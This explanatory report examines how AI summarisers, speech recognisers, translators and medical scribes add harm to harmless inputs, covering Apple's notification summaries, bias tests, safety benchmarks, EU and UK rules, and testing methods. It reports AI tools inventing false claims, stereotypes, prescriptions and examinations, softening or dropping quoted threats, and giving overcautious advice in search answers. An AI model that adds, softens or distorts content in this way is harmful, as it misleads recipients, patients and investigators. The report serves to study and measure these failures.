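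In January 2025, a summary falsely reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. According to HotHardware's *Apple Intelligence Under Fire For Bungling More News Headlines, Apple Responds*, the summary combined two details from a story that involved Nadal and also mentioned someone else coming out as gay.

Phone summaries also misreport private messages. One man's mother wrote to him about a hard hike, and his phone summarised her message as an attempted suicide, according to TrendWatching, a trend research firm. The model may have taken a figure of speech, such as "that hike nearly killed me", literally. He found it funny after the first shock, and his post about it drew over 13 million views on X. TrendWatching thinks the feature is more likely to get short messages wrong than long ones. This is plausible because short messages, which hardly need a summary, give the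 model little context.

### A label, a suspension and a red warning

The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment at the time. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, urged Apple to switch the feature off. The head of the organisation's technology desk said that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice." TechTarget reports that Britain's National Union of Journalists also wanted Apple to remove the feature.

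Apple responded in early January 2025, telling the BBC that the feature was still in beta (a public test version) and that an update in the coming weeks would make clearer when a text was a summary by Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). Until then, the only sign was a small icon with an arrow and two lines of text. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* called the planned remedy rather mild.

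A clearer label helps the BBC, because readers can see that the wording may not be the broadcaster's. It helps Mangione and Nadal much less, because the false claim stays on the screen and readers have to open the article to find out that it is false. Summaries are meant to save readers that step.

Later that month, Apple disabled the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, 9to5Mac reports. They came back in a test version of iOS 26, the next major version of the iPhone's software, and heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* found that the news snippets were still strange. News summaries now carry a big red warning, according to Pearl (2026) in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*. Apple is also reportedly negotiating with publishers to supply Siri, its voice assistant, with current news.

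The suspension applied only to certain categories of app, so the phone still summarized personal messages. A newspaper has staff who notice a false headline and a press office to complain about it, but when a summary misrepresents a colleague's text, the recipient may be the only person who sees the summary, and the colleague never learns of the error.

### What AI Forensics tested

AI Forensics published its study of the model in February 2026. Its researchers wrote an app that used the model through Apple's developer framework, which Apple (2025) says gives "direct access to the on-device foundation language model". This let them feed in thousands of texts and collect the summaries, instead of waiting for suitable messages to arrive on a phone.

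For the ethnicity test, the researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories and made four versions of each. The versions explicitly stated the main character's ethnicity and differed only in that detail. The model summarised each version ten times.

| Main character | Summaries that mention ethnicity |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
| Asian | 89% |

Ten summaries of one story are likely to resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of summaries. Even if each story counts once, a gap as wide as the one between White and Black characters would occur by chance only about one time in 40, and the other gaps are far wider.

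The pattern can give readers a skewed impression of who commits crimes, even if every summary is accurate. Suppose a reader sees only the summaries of 400 crime stories, 100 about each of the four groups. Of the 292 summaries that mention an ethnicity, 53 (18%) are about White people and 175 (60%) are about Hispanic or Asian people.

In the test, the model left "White" out of its summaries more often than "Asian". News writers may well do the same, in which case the model would have learned the habit from their work. AppleInsider takes the result to mean that the model assumes people are White unless told otherwise, but the test cannot show that because every story gave the character's ethnicity.

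The researchers also used 200 real BBC headlines. Summaries kept a woman's first name 80% of the time and a man's 69%, and men appeared more often by surname alone, a form that other research links to higher perceived status, as The Decoder explains. This is weaker evidence than the story test because the headlines are about different men and women, and a summary can reasonably drop the first name of a head of government whom everybody knows by surname.

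The other two tests used ambiguous texts. In the pronoun test, which covered 70,000 scenarios, the model picked a profession 77% of the time, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. The other test used 900 scenarios to cover eight more dimensions, including religion, disability and sexual orientation. Here the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations were stereotyped. For example, it linked a Syrian student to terrorism and described a pregnant applicant as unfit for work.

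The Decoder and AppleInsider both report more than 10,000 summaries, which looks inconsistent with AI Forensics' own figures of 200 stories, 70,000 professional scenarios and 900 social ones. Part of the difference is that AI Forensics counts texts while the press counts summaries, and the 200 stories produced 200 × 4 × 10 = 8,000 summaries. But the pronoun test alone must have produced at least 70,000 summaries, so "more than 10,000" is true but much too low. The press may have left that test out. If the team also ran each BBC headline ten times, the remaining tests would come to 8,000 + 2,000 + 900 = 10,900 summaries. That would explain the press figure, but it is only a guess.

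### From a guess to a statement

The Decoder reproduces one of the social scenarios, in which one of two clients has tested positive but it is unclear which one. Apple's model attributed the positive result to the gay client. A similar invented message might read: "Met two new clients, a gay man and a retired man. One tested positive, please call me."

A faithful summary could begin "One of two clients tested positive", and much depends on the first word. The table gives scores for three candidates for that word, as with "rice" and "lice", and the numbers are again invented.

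| First word | Language prior | Fit with the message | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| "Gay" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 50% |
| "Retired" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |

The message fits "Gay" and "Retired" equally well, because either man could be the one who tested positive. It fits "One" better than both. But the training text often mentions gay men and positive tests together, and in this example that association is strong enough to make "Gay" the most likely word. If the program picks the most likely word, it writes "Gay" and then almost certainly continues with "client tested positive".

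Although the model gave its choice a probability of 50%, the lock screen shows it as a plain statement in the same type as everything else. The recipient has no reason to suspect that the sender never said it. He may also think of HIV, which the message didn't mention either.

With pronouns, the model's guesses closely followed the actual share of women in American professions. This could pass for a defence, since a guess based on real proportions is right more often than a coin toss. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 30% of surgeons are women, and that a message about one of each says "she" made a mistake. If either was equally likely to have made it, the probability that "she" is the nurse is

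$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 75\%$$

A summariser that always names the nurse is then right three times out of four, but all its errors blame a nurse for what a female surgeon did. A hospital manager who reads the summary needs to know which of them was responsible, or that the message is unclear.

### How much of the guessing is stereotyped

The headline percentages for the ambiguous texts are shares of shares, and multiplying them gives a clearer picture. For the social scenarios, the share with an invented stereotype is

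$$0.15 \times 0.72 = 10.8\%$$

or about 97 of the 900. The table does the same for the other results. It includes Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third the size of Apple's, which AI Forensics ran on the same social scenarios. Gemma invented an association in 6% of them, and 59% of those matched a stereotype.

| Model and test | No invented link | Stereotyped link | Other invented link |
|---|---|---|---|
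| Apple, pronouns | 23% | 51.6% | 25.4% |
| Apple, social scenarios | 85% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma3-1B, social scenarios | 94% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

In a quarter of the pronoun summaries, Apple's model made a choice that went against the stereotype or had nothing to do with it, so stereotypes explain only some of its choices. The more basic fault is that it picks a person when the text doesn't make clear who the pronoun refers to. A model with no gender bias that still resolved 77% of the pronouns would attribute things to the wrong person just as often, though without a pattern.

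Pronouns may cause so much more trouble than the social scenarios because a summary makes no sense if it keeps "she" but drops the sentence before it. So the model has to replace the pronoun with a noun, and the only nouns available are the two professions.

The difference between 15% and Gemma's 6% over 900 texts is far too large to be chance, so the task does not force a model to invent links as often as 15% of the time. It is uncertain whether Gemma's invented links are also less prejudiced. There were only about 54 of them, and in a sample that small, 59% is too close to half to rule out that Gemma's choices were random.

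### Are the texts too artificial?

AppleInsider calls the deliberate ambiguity of the test texts "the biggest flaw in the research". People might rarely send messages like these, and a model that fails on them might do well on ordinary ones. AI Forensics partly concedes this, describing its scenarios as "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications" and noting that real messages may contain fewer ambiguous pronouns.

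Some artificiality is unavoidable, because only a text that leaves open who made the mistake can show whether a model relied on the text or on a stereotype. If the text states that the nurse made the mistake, a summary that blames the nurse is correct either way. Gemma received the same odd texts and mostly left the question open, which also counts against the objection.

Real messages may be ambiguous, at least to a machine, more often than AppleInsider supposes. Friends and colleagues write "she's furious" because the reader already knows who "she" is, but the summariser lacks that context. Edited news stories introduce everyone by name, so they are a poor guide to how often messages are ambiguous.

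The study doesn't provide a rate for everyday use. AppleInsider points out that even a small rate matters across hundreds of millions of devices. Suppose Apple's software writes a billion summaries a day and one message in 100,000 resembles the social scenarios. Of those 10,000 messages, 10.8%, or 1,080 a day, would be summarized with an invented stereotype. If one message in a thousand resembles the scenarios, the number rises to 108,000. Nobody has published the true share, so the scale of use shows only that the daily number is probably not zero.

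*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) offers some evidence from real texts. Psychologists rated summaries that three other language models wrote of people's accounts of their own lives. The summaries contained more racial stereotypes about Black people than about White people, and more gender stereotypes about men than about women. For two of the three models, the psychologists also found the summaries of White people's and women's stories more faithful. They often remarked that the models skipped or glossed over painful events. Long life stories are very different from phone alerts, and some of the stereotypes may have come from the speakers. Still, the result makes it less likely that biased summaries appear only when a researcher writes the source.

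Another weakness of the study is that AI Forensics tested the model rather than Apple's notification feature, which may use its own prompt and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes a model for one job. Either could make the feature's summaries more careful or less careful than those in the study. AppleInsider considers the study's set-up closest to what users of other companies' messaging apps would get.

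Apple could settle this by running the same texts through the real feature. AppleInsider's account of the study includes no response from the company. Apple promises in its published principles to "avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". It has since replaced the model, which AI Forensics considers powerful enough to count as general-purpose AI under EU law. Apple says the new generation, built with Google, includes another on-device model with three billion parameters. The percentages above may not hold for the new model.

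### Google's advice about being alone with someone

In August 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated text above its search results, gave similarly prejudiced answers to a harmless sentence. After a Reddit user noticed this, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, repeated the test by searching for "I'm alone with an African". The answer told anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. It added that being alone with another person is a concern only for someone who feels threatened, but then again suggested that the user leave the area. A search about an Indian brought similar advice.

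The search mentioned no danger, so the warning looks like the accusation that Instagram added to Palestinian profiles. The case is borderline because AI Overviews is not a narrow-task tool. It uses web pages to answer a query and has no source to reproduce faithfully, and some of the prejudice may have come from those pages.

A search engine also has to guess what the user wants from a typed query. People seldom type a bare statement into a search engine, and somebody who types "I'm alone with" a stranger might be frightened, but here the cautious guess was insulting. A notification summariser has no such reason to guess, because the recipient asked nothing and the message's author meant something definite by it.

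The advice was racist if Google shows the emergency services only for some nationalities. It was merely overcautious if "I'm alone with a Norwegian" or "I'm alone with my dentist" also brings them up, because the system would then be reacting to the phrase "alone with". The Reddit user complained of drastically different responses, which suggests that the system is reacting to nationality.

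## Why safety work designed for chatbots misses these tools

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, put filters before and after the model, and run benchmarks to measure how much harmful text still gets through. They designed most of these safeguards for users who ask for something harmful, but Whisper produced a sexual sentence about a girl and her cat when nobody had asked for one.

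### Refusal training needs a request

Refusal training teaches a model which kinds of request to turn down. People or another model compare several answers to the same request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and prefer the answer that declines. Further training then makes such answers more likely. But Whisper gets no written request, and a notification summariser gets the same harmless one every time, to shorten a message.

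Even chat models have had little training on harmful text in conversion tasks. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) read 500 entries from hh-rlhf, which they call the largest public dataset for training on human feedback. None resembled a translation task, so such tasks probably make up less than 0.6% of the dataset. AI companies' private datasets may differ.

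Whisper and NLLB-200 learned from matched pairs of source and output, which did not teach them to refuse anything. Refusal training might not have helped, because a Whisper that declined requests for sexual text would still have had to choose each next token in a transcript. Retraining on noise paired with empty transcripts did reduce invented text, by teaching the model when to write nothing.

Safety tuning might still help indirectly by making violent and obscene words less likely in general. That would keep some of them out of fairy tales, but it would also remove some that people really said.

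### A witness who quotes a threat

Suppose a witness tells the police over a bad phone line, "He said he'd kill me." The sound fits "kill" and "bill" equally well, and the language prior favours "kill" by nine to one, so the recogniser gets it right. Now suppose that safety tuning makes "kill" 20 times less likely relative to "bill":

$$\frac{P(\text{kill})}{P(\text{bill})} = \frac{9}{20} \times 1 = 0.45$$

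In this example, which uses invented numbers, safety tuning lowers the probability of "kill" from 90% to 31% when the sound favours neither word. The statement then reads "He said he'd bill me." On a clear recording, where the sound favours "kill" by ten to one, the odds are still 4.5 to one in favour of "kill", and the transcript keeps the threat. If safety tuning has this effect at all, it will do the most damage where the audio is poor.

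A chatbot can avoid threats because nobody needs it to produce any particular words. A tool that transcribes a witness's recorded statement to police has to keep any threat the witness reports, and must not add one. If the tool refuses to transcribe the sentence containing the threat, the police can at least see that something is missing. If it softens the sentence to "He said he'd be angry with me", they have no reason to check the recording. If it adds "so I got a knife", it incriminates the witness.

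### Filters that see only one side

An input filter checks what goes into the model, and an output filter checks what comes out. The table shows what each would do if it recognised harmful text perfectly.

| Source | Output | What happened | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | The tool added harm | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| Harmful | Harmful | The tool was faithful | Blocks it | Blocks it |
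| Harmful | Harmless | The tool lost or softened something | Blocks it | Lets it through |

The input filter gets the first two rows wrong. It passes the story about the cat, so Whisper can still add its harmful sentence, and it blocks the witness's statement. The output filter catches added harm, but it also blocks the witness's own words.

How much this matters depends on how often the sources themselves contain harmful language. In a set of 10,000 short stretches of police interviews, 500 might contain a real threat or insult. If Whisper added harmful text to 0.45% of the 10,000, its rate on AphasiaBank by the broad definition, it would make 45 additions. A perfect output filter would flag about 545 stretches, and in 92% of those the harmful words would be the speaker's own. On 10,000 stretches of fairy tales with no such language, the same filter would flag only the 45 additions.

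A filter can separate the first row from the second only if it also checks the source, as MinTox does for translation. Even MinTox lets through an added insult if the original message was already rude. Speech is harder to filter because the source is audio. A filter that compares words first needs a second transcript, which may also contain invented text.

### What chat models do with harmful text in harmless tasks

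Chu and colleagues tested how general models handle source text that is itself harmful. They had an uncensored language model write texts on subjects such as hatred, self-harm and graphic violence, and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation classifier flagged as harmful. They paired each text with nine harmless tasks, including translating, summarising and polishing it, and gave every pair to nine models. This produced 12,213 answers per model, which the same classifier labelled as harmful or harmless.

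Translation produced harmful output in 51% of cases on average, summarising in 40% and polishing in 32%. Tasks that drew mainly on the model's own knowledge, such as writing new posts on the text's topic, did so in 7%. Averaged over all nine tasks, the rate was 4.3% for Llama 3, 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 43.8% for Qwen3, which reached 95.6% on translation alone.

Chu and colleagues count these answers as failures. They point out that a professional code of ethics requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public, such as texts on weapon production. But by the standard for narrow-task tools, most of the harmful translations were successes. The study also rated how closely each answer was based on the supplied text, from 1 to 5, and harmful translations averaged 4.94, which indicates that the harm came from the source.

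The other 49% may include refusals, translations that softened the text, and translations that the classifier missed, since it agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. The study does not separate these possibilities, so it gives no rate for softening, the fault that would do the most damage to a witness statement.

There is a good case for refusing to translate working instructions for a weapon, because a translation lets more people use them. The case is much weaker for threats and hate speech, such as the Burmese post that called for killing Muslims, because police, journalists and content moderators often need to read them.

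In a further test with 94 hateful texts, Chu and colleagues told six models to check the material for safety before translating it. The share of harmful translations fell from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to below 5% for the other five. The models could evidently recognise hateful text, but they mostly didn't act on it unless told to check. A company that puts such an instruction in its tool's built-in prompt could make quoted slurs disappear from transcripts without users learning why.

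Several models also refused more often when the whole text was hateful than when the hateful part made up a tenth of a longer document. A tool may therefore be more likely to refuse a short voicemail that contains only a threat than a long statement that includes the same threat.

### Would a safety-tuned general model do better?

Companies are already moving narrow tasks to general models, and some results are encouraging. Gemma 3 added fewer insults than NLLB-200 when translating into English, and GPT-4o speech recognisers hallucinated less than Whisper in OpenAI's own tests.

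Other results suggest the opposite. Qwen2-Audio was more likely than Whisper to write an expected word instead of the spoken one, and vision-language models invented text for damaged microfilm. The summariser on Apple's phones, which added stereotypes, is itself a general model.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety tuning, since the systems also differ in size, training data and age. The improvements may come from better translation and speech recognition rather than from safety tuning. A fair test would compare the same model's output on the same harmless sources before and after safety tuning.

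Safety training also doesn't reliably predict how a model will treat the source. Llama 3 and Qwen3 have both had it, yet their results differ tenfold in Chu and colleagues' test. Newer models are not reliably stricter either, since GPT-5.2 passed on harmful material more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo (35.5% against 21.7%). A hospital or court that switches to a general model may get fewer invented sentences, but the model may also refuse, soften quotations or follow instructions spoken in the recording.

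### Benchmarks with no harmless sources

A typical safety benchmark sends a model written requests and scores its replies. It cannot be used on a speech recogniser, which takes audio as input. A summariser could be scored this way, but the score would measure how it handles requests for things like bomb instructions, which do not appear in prompts to summarise notifications.

Chu and colleagues' collection comes closer to covering these tools because it includes conversion tasks. But all 1,357 of its source texts are harmful, and harmful content that a tool adds is easiest to recognise when the source is harmless. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every text in the collection and still add a made-up crime when converting a harmless message.

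Research on harmful output has a similar gap. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies found by searching titles and abstracts for a word about harm together with a word about language models, such as "GPT" or "Llama". The search terms did not include "speech recognition" or "translation", so a study of Whisper would turn up only if its title or abstract mentioned a language model or a company named in the search terms. The review then kept only papers about the safety of large language models, so it would probably have excluded the Whisper study anyway.

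This scope was reasonable for a survey of language models, and Zhang and colleagues cover unintended harm. One of their definitions of bias fits a summariser that draws sweeping conclusions from its source without enough evidence. But a developer who relied on such surveys for a list of known risks could easily miss the work on captions and transcripts.

### A quality defect or a safety problem?

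An engineer might object that this is a quality problem, not a safety problem, because nobody attacks the tool, it has no harmful aim, and a recogniser that made no mistakes would add no harm. Calling it a safety problem might even make things worse, if the company responds with a mask that hides what people really said along with the tool's errors.

The objection is right about most of the remedies, since voice detectors, cleaner training pairs and better microphones are ordinary engineering. It is much less convincing about what to measure, because an average error rate counts a mistaken "crap" the same as a mistaken "crib". Other industries also treat defects that can injure people, such as faulty brakes, as a safety matter even when nobody intends harm.

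The clearest examples come from medicine. AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file, and the NHS in England uses 27 different ones. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes errors that Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned about.

| Error | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| "Null demyelination" lost the word "null", and the patient was told they had nerve damage | A deletion that creates a diagnosis |
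| A drug with a similar name replaced the one prescribed | Substitution |
| The note told the patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed | Invention |
| An instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine was missing | Omission, so not added harm |

No toxicity filter would flag any of these examples. In the first, deleting a single word was enough to change a reassuring result into a report of disease.

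Healthwatch received 44 stories from people who chose to send them in, which is too small and selective a sample to estimate an error rate. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), published six weeks before the errors made the news, states that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians do in their own notes. Some patients had found errors that staff missed. One, a healthcare professional, spotted a misdiagnosis in her summary and was told it was a "typo".

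Healthwatch also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. Nearly 90% of those who had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Some of them had no scribe at their appointment, but any who did had no particular reason to check the note for a machine's mistakes. While 48% would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine check, only 23% would be comfortable with one in a conversation about domestic abuse. Patients repeat real threats in those conversations, and a scribe that softened those threats could remove evidence.

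Doctors report mixed experiences with AI scribes. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Among those users, 45 saw errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 78 rated the notes better than standard ones. A scribe may well improve the average note and still produce a few dangerous ones, so a quality score alone is not enough to show that it is safe.

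Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated consultations. The scribes, which the provincial government had recommended, regularly produced incorrect and hallucinated notes that could lead to "inadequate or harmful treatment plans", according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

### Speech recognisers under the EU's AI Act

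The EU's AI Act gives special duties to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain which models count. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

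A large speech recogniser could meet both conditions, because a transcript is generated text, but the guidelines exclude it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a model above the threshold that can competently do only "a narrow set of tasks (transcribing speech)" and therefore isn't general-purpose. The law firm Freshfields lists models that only enlarge images as another exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

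The exclusion removes less protection than it may seem to. Most providers of general-purpose models have to document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise their training data. These duties could give a hospital useful information about a recogniser's limitations, but they do not include a test for added harm. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them for such risks and report serious incidents. Other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply to transcription products.

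Apple's on-device summariser is easier to bring under the Act. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training text. One of the Commission's reference models fits this rule, with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² operations. A model with three billion parameters, like Apple's, would cross the threshold at

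$$\frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 3 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{12}$$

or 5.6 trillion tokens. AI Forensics concluded that Apple's model does cross it and might even pose systemic risk because of its reach, as The Decoder reports. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, which would take a hundred times as much text. The Commission would therefore have to designate the model individually, and the argument would have to rest on the number of people it affects, since such a small model is far from the most capable.

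Apple has not signed the voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. AI Forensics notes that Apple benefits from a transition period, which gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2025. The model that has since replaced the one in the study would not qualify if the Commission treats it as new.

### Why the UK does not class scribes as medical devices

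Britain's regulator for medicines and medical devices, the MHRA, made a similar distinction in July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device.

The MHRA's main reason is that the law classifies a product by its intended purpose, which depends on what the manufacturer claims for it. A product is a medical device only if it is intended for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, and use in a clinic is not enough. Software that reproduces a medical textbook may help a doctor make a diagnosis, but it only reproduces the book. The MHRA similarly regards writing up a consultation as administrative work, which a clinician can correct.

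The same scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A product that files its notes without review and orders tests on its own is also a device.

This scheme handles added harm poorly. It exempts scribes that are not intended to provide information beyond what was discussed, but a scribe that invents a prescription does provide such information. The MHRA says that unintended output does not in itself give a product a new purpose, so a scribe that makes up a diagnosis remains an administrative tool. The regulator calls hallucination a well-known behaviour and wants manufacturers to reduce the risk through design before they resort to warnings. But its guidance leaves the safe use of non-device products to other bodies, including NHS England.

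The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that AI scribes do more than take dictation, because they select what is important enough to include. It also warns that two similar products may face different rules because they are marketed differently, and that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors. Critics in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* add that doctors have had no training in assessing the accuracy of these products. The MHRA relies mainly on doctors' review to catch errors, but a note still reads normally when the scribe has dropped the word "null", so doctors could miss the mistake.

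Regulating scribes as medical devices would not necessarily have caught such errors. The NHS previously required suppliers on its list of scribes to register their products as Class I devices, the lowest class. Only devices in Class IIa and above must be certified by an outside body, so the old rule did not guarantee an independent test either. It did subject manufacturers to legal duties, which the physicians want to keep.

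The rules may still change. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an investigation into the use of scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*. It also welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, which include whether a busy doctor reads the draft. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, including that one, in October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

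## How to test a tool for harm that it adds

### Why average accuracy fails

Suppose that Whisper transcribes every word of a 1,000-word interview correctly but adds the nine-word sentence about fondling from the Fluffy transcript. The word error rate (WER) is 9/1,000, or 0.9%. A transcript of the same interview whose only errors are nine uses of "a" in place of "the" has the same WER. If an update corrected ten wrong articles but added the sentence about fondling, WER would fall by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer could report an improvement.

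Character error rate has the same flaw. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) compares two misreadings of a single letter. Any reader can correct "strategicallv", but "ACFD" in place of the agency acronym "AGFD" names a different organisation, and nobody can detect the error without checking the scan.

WER can also be high when nothing is wrong. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) shows this with constructed sentence pairs. Writing "They came over to eat with us" for "They joined us for dinner" gives a WER of 120%, although the meaning is the same. Writing "He destroyed the fence" for "He painted the fence" changes the meaning but gives only 25%.

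A high WER is therefore not a reliable sign of invented text. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) describes recognisers trained on mismatched transcripts, and Koenecke and colleagues cite its conclusion that WER "cannot differentiate between hallucinatory and non-hallucinatory models". Some ways of averaging WER make the problem worse. Alsayegh and Masood capped each recording's WER at 100% so that a few extreme outputs would not dominate the mean. That is sensible for comparing typical accuracy, but a transcript that adds fifty invented words to five spoken ones can then score no worse than a transcript that gets all five words wrong.

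A test for added harm can go in this order:

1. Collect ordinary inputs from the people who will use the tool.
2. Add inputs that carry little information.
3. Add inputs from groups that the tool is likely to serve worse.
4. Run every input several times.
5. Score both source and output for harm, and count only the increase.
6. Have people review the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest.
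7. Weight the confirmed cases by what the output is for.

### Choosing the inputs

Unlike convenient test sets, ordinary inputs show how often users will meet a failure. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested about 20 speech models on up to 1,000 recordings from each of 13 collections. They measured both the word error rate (WER) and the share of recordings with a hallucination.

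| Recordings | Whisper large-v3: WER | Whisper large-v3: hallucinations | Qwen2-Audio: WER | Qwen2-Audio: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% | 25.5% | 22.8% |
| Supreme Court speech | 18.8% | 15.4% | 35.3% | 37.1% |

A hospital that chose a tool by its word error rate (WER) on audiobooks would pick Qwen2-Audio, which hallucinated five times as often as Whisper on consultations. Whisper's WER is almost the same for consultations and court speech, but its hallucination rate is more than three times as high in court. The hallucination rates are rough because a language model, GPT-4o mini, did the labelling. It agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time.

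Real inputs are often private, so testers write their own or hire actors, and the two methods can give different results. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. They found failures in 43.4% of the notes from British consultations between real clinicians and actors, but in only 18.3% of the notes from scenarios they had written themselves to provoke errors. The consultations differ in other ways too, but invented scripts may be too tidy to reveal some failures.

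Even a large ordinary sample may contain few inputs that make a tool guess, so testers should add silence, noise, blank and damaged pages, made-up words and ambiguous messages. Many of these are easy to score. For example, any word transcribed from silence is invented. A telephone consultation is also easy to score for invented examinations, because it cannot include a physical one. Two of the three scribes still documented a physical examination. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note described the rash.

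A tool can pass all such tests by writing nothing, so some inputs must be difficult but readable. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) includes such inputs in its test of how well models read handwritten Indian prescriptions. Annotators labelled every field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible, which helps separate fabrication, where a model fills in an absent field, from omission, where it leaves a blurred but recoverable field blank. For speech, *MondegreensEval* has 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly identical but mean different things, which shows how readily a model's prior for likely wording overrides the sound.

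Inputs with little information can show that a tool invents text, but not how often users will see it. The text a tool invents during pure silence may also be milder than what it invents in conversations, so sentences that break off and pauses after a complete sentence are better for provoking harmful text.

Testers need enough inputs from people the tool may serve worse. Koenecke and colleagues expect their aphasia result to extend to very old people, non-native speakers and people with other speech impairments, and want them to help design the tests. For translation and summaries, it is often easier to change one detail and leave the rest of the text unchanged, as AI Forensics did with ethnicity. This approach misses any group the testers didn't think to include.

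Small groups also produce falsely reassuring results. If a tool adds no harm in 40 recordings of people with a stammer, the true rate could still be about 7%. RxScribe Bench withholds some results when too few observations support them, and a report on group differences could do the same.

### Repeated runs and the increase in harm

Some tools give different outputs for the same input. The AphasiaBank team found 187 failing segments across two runs, but an average of only 156 in each, so a single run would have missed about one in six. Somil and colleagues run each prescription three times, starting afresh each time. A few repeats are usually enough, since running one recording 1,000 times reveals little about other recordings. Testers still have to compare each output with its source, because some invented content appears in every run.

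The next step is to separate added harm from harm that was already there. If H is a harm score, such as the output of a toxicity classifier, the quantity to measure is

$$\Delta H = H(\text{output}) - H(\text{source})$$

For speech, testers should score the source from a human transcript. If the output's harm score is higher than the source's, the tool may have added harm. Testers should list cases with lower output scores separately, because the tool may have softened a threat. If they average the increases and decreases together, the two can cancel out, and a tool that softens one threat and invents another could get a perfect score.

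The subtraction also fails when the harm moves from one person to another. Suppose a witness says "He said he'd kill me" and the transcript reads "I said I'd kill him." Both sentences are about equally violent, so ΔH is near zero, but the transcript makes the witness appear to confess to a threat.

The score also misses harm expressed in polite words. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation company, give an example in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026). An English sentence referred to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea, which the sentence did not mention. The guess may have been right, but in another context a similar guess could put the blame on the wrong country. Vasileva and Sim find such small, plausible additions the hardest to detect. One of their methods tries to match each translated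 word to the source and flags runs of two or three unmatched words. It misses single added words because flagging every unmatched word would raise too many false alarms.

Checking facts as well as tone is a partial remedy. Gardella and colleagues propose marking the names, dates, identifiers and key facts in each document and scoring those separately. Testers could also list every person, crime, diagnosis and medicine in the output and look for each one in the source. That would catch the North Korea error and an invented antibiotic, but not a summariser that mentions ethnicity more often for some groups than for others.

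### Who decides what counts as a failure

People should review every output the scores flag, because many flags will be false alarms. They should also review a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases the scores missed. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 100,000 outputs and reviewers confirm 40. They then read 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged outputs and find one more case. This suggests that the filter missed about 50 cases and found fewer than half of the total. Even if all 2,000 outputs had been clean, the filter could still have missed up to about 150 cases.

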